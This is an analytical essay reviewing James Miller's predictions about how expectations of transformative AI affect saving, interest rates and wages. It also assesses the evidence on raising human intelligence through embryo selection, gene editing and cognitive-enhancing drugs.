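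Miller made the point about saving before the book. The Kurzweil Library's *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008) summarizes a talk in which he predicted that believers in a singularity would save less for retirement, and that this would raise interest rates. He also expected them to pay more for safer cars and construction machinery, to improve their chances of living to see it. People who expect either riches or extinction have less reason to save, but only those who expect a wonderful future have more reason to drive carefully.

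The list in *Expecting the Future* (Miller, 2023) also includes education and government debt. Young people may study less if they think AI will make their skills obsolete before middle age. Suppose a degree costs $150,000 in fees and lost wages and adds $15,000 a year to someone's pay. It takes ten years to break even, ignoring interest, so a student whose skills become worthless after five years loses half the investment. Politicians may borrow more because they expect an AI boom to repay the debt. The US government was on course to borrow about 6% of GDP in 2026, but it has run large deficits for many years, so we can't infer that expectations about AI were the reason.

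Miller adds that AI development might slow just before an expected intelligence explosion. According to Hanson, this would happen if investors thought everyone else would gain or lose as much as they would. There was no sign of such a slowdown in the summer of 2026. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. This borrowing counts against the prediction only if an explosion is close and investors know it.

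### What interest rates reveal

The effect on saving has had the most serious test, because economists can measure interest rates every day. A simplified version of the standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, no risk of extinction and 2% expected growth, the real interest rate is 3%. It would be 31% if people expected 30% growth, and 13% if they expected 2% growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction.

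In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test what investors expect. They found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. The evidence supports the link that Miller's prediction depends on, though much of it is correlational and the bond data cover only a few decades.

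Real interest rates are much too low for markets to expect a singularity soon. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within the normal historical range. Robertson reported about 3% in August. Either transformative AI is a long way off, as Chow and colleagues argued in an earlier post, or investors are badly underestimating it.

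Rates have risen, however, and analysts disagree about AI's part. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI in October, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity. On those figures, Miller's mechanism could account for at most 14% of the rise. Some of AI's effect comes from companies borrowing to build data centers, which raises rates even if nobody saves less.

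Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, the rate markets expected on ten-year borrowing a decade ahead didn't fall with them. One week is weak evidence, especially since Yardeni had seen yields drop during October's AI scare. But a rate that far ahead ought to reflect any belief investors have in Miller's future.

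The most careful study of how markets react to AI news finds the opposite of what Miller predicted. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major model releases from late 2022 to the end of 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner.

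In a basic model, the average release would have cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if faster progress in AI made investors expect less growth and think both doom and bliss less likely. One explanation Andrews and Farboodi consider is that the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who set the price of safe bonds may then expect to become poorer, and so save more.

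In two models by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI's effect on interest rates depends on who gets the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI takes over all human labor and that each household receives a share of the AI workers in proportion to its wealth at that point. Households all save more to get a larger share, so nobody gets ahead. Interest rates still rise, to between 10% and 16%, because money lent to someone else doesn't count toward the lender's share. In a newer model, which Marginal Revolution summarizes in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

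So a high interest rate wouldn't prove that people were saving less, and a low one doesn't prove that they expect nothing unusual. A better test of Miller's claim would compare saving and schooling between people who expect AGI soon and similar people who don't.

### Cheap copies and wages

Maresca's savers are preparing for a future much like the book's scenario in which labor is worthless and investors are rich. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people will save less, because someone who expects to lose all income from work but still need money should save as much as possible.

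An economy full of brain emulations could push wages down. Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and an emulation can do the same work on hardware that costs $10 an hour to run. The first owner of such an emulation might charge $39. But software is easy to copy, so other owners would undercut that price until it was close to $10, and the human accountant would have to accept about the same or find other work. The emulations would do badly too, since competition would leave them with just enough to pay for their hardware. Miller notes in chapter 13 that, according to Hanson, many could die from poverty or obsolescence. Miller uses the word "dystopian" once but otherwise passes no overall judgment on this future.

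Wages might not fall until long after the first emulation is invented. In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller's 2008 guest post in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the makers of the first emulation spend $300 million to rent computing power for a thousand hours. The emulation thinks at perhaps a tenth of human speed, so each hour of human-equivalent thought costs $3 million. If the cost halved every two years, it would take about 33 years to reach $30. Miller argued that people would see this coming and change their behavior years before emulations dominated the economy.

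They might get much less warning now. Epoch AI puts the fall in the cost of running AI models at ninefold a year, and at that rate the same drop would take little more than five years. Wages would hardly change for most of that time, because an AI that costs $3,000 an hour is no more of a threat to an accountant than one that costs $3 million. Healthy employment figures are therefore weak evidence that wages are safe.

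Brooks reports that the US jobs data published on November 6, 2026 showed a gain of 165,000 jobs, more than twice what forecasters had expected. A national total can hide losses among particular groups, such as young programmers, and it doesn't measure what the new jobs pay. But the gain is hard to reconcile with AI already replacing workers across the economy. Epoch AI's test of office work also suggests that AI can't yet fully replace a worker, which is the condition for Miller's prediction.

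A collapse in wages need not bring down the economy. In a widely read essay from February 2026, Citrini imagined output rising while workers lost the income to buy anything. Halperin was unconvinced, because whatever the economy produces is also somebody's income, and somebody has to spend it. The harder problem is who would receive that income. Halperin thought rapid growth could pay for a universal basic income, but had no clear idea how governments would share out the gains.

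Not every investor would grow rich. The competition that drives wages down to the cost of running a copy would also drive down the profits of the companies that sell the copies. Most of the gains would go to customers and to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, perhaps chips, electricity or land. An investor who correctly expected wages to fall as the book describes could still lose money by buying shares in the wrong AI company.

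## Raising human intelligence with genes and drugs

Miller's forecast also includes cognitive enhancement, which means raising human intelligence through genetic selection or editing, drugs or training. The book covers it at length because smarter people could speed up science and economic growth even if AI stalled. In the 2013 interview with Danaylov, Miller discussed his own use of neurofeedback, a form of training in which people watch a live display of their brain activity and try to change it.

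A modest rise in average intelligence could matter a good deal because it has its largest effect at the top. If everyone gained five IQ points, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 260. In the publisher's scenario of IQ-raising drugs for Alzheimer's patients and soldiers, world economic growth rises by a percentage point. An extra point of growth every year for 40 years would make the world almost 50% richer than it would otherwise be.

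The publisher says Miller also "reveals" that natural selection has been raising human intelligence for the past few thousand years. Some of the best evidence for this came after the book. In 2024 the geneticists Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from more than 8,000 ancient people from Europe and western Asia with DNA from people alive today. They found that genetic variants now associated with higher intelligence scores, more schooling and higher incomes had become more common over 14,000 years. They warned that these traits were measured in modern industrial societies, so it is unclear which traits helped people in the past.

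The historian Emily Merchant doubts that we can learn much about intelligence itself from such variants. In an article from UC Davis, she points out that a genetic score for schooling explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of color. The drop among siblings suggests that much of the score reflects family circumstances. Miller's claim is plausible for one part of the world, but far from settled.

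### How much embryo selection can add

Embryo selection means using predicted traits to choose which embryo from fertility treatment to implant. A clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score and, if the pregnancy fails, tries the one with the next-highest.

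The expected gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is approximately

*i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*v*/2)

Here *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people differ. The 2 is there because genetic variation among siblings is only half that of the whole population. The term *i*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* embryos should be above the average one, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

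*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis first written in 2016, assumed that common genetic variants could explain 33% of the variation in IQ scores. On that assumption, selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 9 IQ points (1.54 × 15 × √0.165). This is an upper bound for the method, and selection using the polygenic scores available in 2016 would have added only about 3 points.

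The highest recent figure comes from Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that sells embryo selection. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company tested its 2026 model on about 40,000 siblings and found that it explained about 19% of the variation. The formula then gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, close to the company's figure of 7.2. Nucleus also advertises a difference of 14.3 points, but that compares the highest of the ten embryos with the lowest, which parents would not otherwise choose on purpose.

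| Share of IQ variation explained | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---:|---:|
| 33% (upper bound from 2016) | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 19% (Nucleus's figure for 2026) | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 14% (a critic's estimate of the maximum) | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 4.9% (an earlier published score) | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The 14% comes from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on a geneticist's blog, The Infinitesimal. The post draws on a large study of siblings. If 14% is the maximum, Nucleus's 19% is impossible, but the two figures may measure slightly different things. Short intelligence tests contain a lot of random error, which no genetic score can predict. If error made up 40% of the variation in test results, a maximum of 14% for the test would become about 23% for the underlying ability. Other researchers' scores have been weaker than Nucleus's. Lin, Procopio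 and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, put the best prediction of cognitive abilities at 11%, even among unrelated people.

Intelligence has no major genetic markers, and critics often raise this as an objection to selecting embryos for it. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* contrasts intelligence with Huntington's disease, which a single gene causes. Selection doesn't need a major marker, because many small genetic effects can add up to a useful prediction, but without one the prediction for any given embryo is very uncertain.

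### From the formula to a baby

Few patients have ten good embryos. The usual number is around five, and some of those are lost in freezing, fail to implant or end in miscarriage. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, the gain from the 2016 score fell from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Nucleus's score would raise these gains to between one and two points. Younger couples who went through IVF (in vitro fertilization) solely to select an embryo would probably do better, since they would have more embryos to choose from.

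Couples can't easily solve this by making more embryos, because each extra one adds less than the last. By The Infinitesimal's figures, selecting for education among ten embryos adds about ten months of schooling, and gaining another ten months would take 1,000 embryos. The gain is also smaller if the parents are genetically similar, since their embryos then differ less.

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from adults whose IQ researchers could already measure. The closest thing to a real trial tested height, which is much easier to predict than intelligence. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, researchers computed scores for the grown children of 28 families. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. The families were large, so guessing would have found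 the tallest child less often, but a couple who had paid for the tallest child would usually not have got it.

### What companies sell

The first baby from this kind of selection was born in 2020. By May 2026, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or perhaps hundreds of babies had been born as a result. Orchid predicts only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus's predictions extend to acne and left-handedness. The price can reach $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. At that price, parents using Nucleus's score to choose among five embryos would pay more than $9,000 per expected IQ point, assuming no embryos were lost.

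The companies told NPR that they had validated their predictions carefully, but Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told it that the scores were "not yet ready for prime time", especially for complicated traits such as IQ. Klugman also worries that parents who select for one trait may unknowingly select for a disease. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* is more optimistic, because variants that raise intelligence tend to go with lower disease risk, and parents can select on several traits together. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that there wasn't enough evidence of safety or effectiveness to offer polygenic screening to patients. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, wants policymakers to consider banning it, with a possible later exception for serious diseases.

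In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry runs to police itself, recommended that Nucleus Genomics change or drop some of its claims about embryo screening. According to Radar Digital, the division found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (Biotech Times, 2026) reports that the company will appeal.

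The division can be right about this even if the average gain is real. Suppose the score explains 19% of the differences in IQ between siblings. Of two siblings chosen at random, the one with the higher score would then have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a real advantage across many families, but it is weak grounds for telling one couple which embryo will be the smartest.

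### More embryos, or better ones

Larger gains would need a different technology. If scientists could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple might choose among hundreds of embryos. With 500 embryos and Nucleus's score, the formula gives about 14 points. Researchers have made progress on producing such eggs in mice, but no clinic can yet do it for people. A more extreme proposal is to turn the best embryos into stem cells, make eggs and sperm from those, and repeat the selection over many generations in the laboratory. According to the cost-benefit analysis, this is possible in principle but perhaps decades away.

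Gene editing could go further, because it can add useful variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

Intelligence is much harder to edit than a trait controlled by a single gene. Each edit would add very little, so a large gain would require many edits, and every edit risks damaging the DNA somewhere else. Scientists also don't know which variants to change. A variant can predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it with another variant that affects the brain, and editing the first would do nothing. In an essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025), an enthusiast for "superbabies" makes the case conditional on a safe and reliable way to edit embryos, which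 doesn't yet exist.

### Drugs for soldiers and patients

Miller's hopes for drugs are easier to test, since researchers can run a trial in hours or weeks instead of waiting for a child to grow up. Modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment that armed forces have tried on tired pilots, is the obvious example of a drug for keeping soldiers alert. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) is a common treatment for attention deficit disorder.

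In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined placebo-controlled trials of modafinil and methylphenidate in healthy adults who had slept normally. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations across 14 studies. Methylphenidate improved it by 0.21 across 24 studies, most clearly in recall and sustained attention. These effects would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ scale. But the trials measured narrow tasks shortly after people took the drug, so they don't show a lasting rise in general intelligence.

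Even these benefits may not carry over to more complicated work. In a double-blind trial published in 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and a placebo, each on a different day. The volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. On the drugs they spent longer and tried more combinations, but found less valuable sets than on the placebo. People who feel such a drug helps them may be noticing the extra effort.

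The evidence that Alzheimer's drugs improve healthy minds is weaker. In 2002 Jerome Yesavage and colleagues trained 18 healthy pilots in a flight simulator, then gave them either donepezil, a standard Alzheimer's drug, or a placebo for 30 days. The pilots on donepezil remembered their training better. The result is encouraging, but the trial was very small, and a 2010 review by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues found no consistent improvement in healthy people. Newer drugs such as lecanemab clear a protein called amyloid from the brain and modestly slow patients' decline, but this doesn't show that they would improve a healthy mind, and lecanemab can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. None of these drugs comes close to one that could add a percentage point to world economic growth.

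### Inequality and interest rates

A cheap pill might reduce inequality, as the publisher's description predicts, especially if it helped the people with the most to gain. Embryo selection at $50,000 would increase inequality, at least at first. Live Science (2026) points out that most Americans can't afford it and that Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover IVF. Fortune (2017) warned that genetic advantages could build up over generations because wealthy people tend to marry each other.

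In Business Insider's *Genetically enhancing our children could raise interest rates* (2016), Miller expected rich parents to be the first to enhance their children. He thought that liberals would then demand subsidies for the poor, and that American conservatives would support them for fear of falling behind China. That is a reasonable guess if the gains are large, but voters are less likely to pay for IVF on a huge scale to gain an IQ point or two.

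The main argument of that article is that smarter children could raise interest rates before they are old enough to work. Miller asked readers to imagine that by 2021 clinics were producing babies with 15 extra IQ points, and that experts expected another 50 within ten years. Governments would borrow more against the taxes these children would pay. Companies would invest more, because equipment and buildings are worth more with a skilled workforce. People would save less for old age, as they might if they expected a boom from AI. With more borrowing and less saving, interest rates would have to rise.

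The logic is sound, but ordinary embryo selection could not produce a gain nearly that large. To get 15 points from ten embryos, a score would have to explain about 84% of the variation in IQ, which is probably more than genes account for in total. Selection would also be limited to children conceived by IVF, which, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, will probably never account for more than about 10% of US births. If all of those children gained five points, the national average would rise by half a point, too little to matter much to bond investors.

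Miller's forecast was more cautious than the imagined scenario. Relying on the physicist Steve Hsu and on Khan, he wrote that clinics might be able to raise children's expected intelligence significantly within five to ten years, or by 2026 at the latest. Companies did start selling the service in time, but it is doubtful that one or two points for a typical patient counts as "significantly".

### Science or regulation?

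Slow progress in biological enhancement had disappointed Miller, and in the 2024 interview he and Khan discussed whether the cause was the limits of the science or issues of governance and ethics.

Science looks like a bigger obstacle to embryo selection than regulation. American companies can legally sell IQ predictions to anyone who can pay, but the gains are still small because patients have few embryos and the scores are imprecise. Researchers were also free to run the drug trials, which found little effect. Regulation matters more for editing, which many governments ban in embryos, but even without the bans, scientists wouldn't know which variants to change.

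The argument that law and ethics have held back genetic enhancement is strongest for cloning, because a clone would inherit a genius's genes without anyone having to understand them. Miller ended the interview by arguing for a program to clone von Neumann and Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. Many countries ban human cloning, and scientists have done little research on how to do it safely. Cloning would also be slow, since a clone of von Neumann born in 2027 would be only 23 in 2050, around the time Miller expects AI to make humans obsolete.
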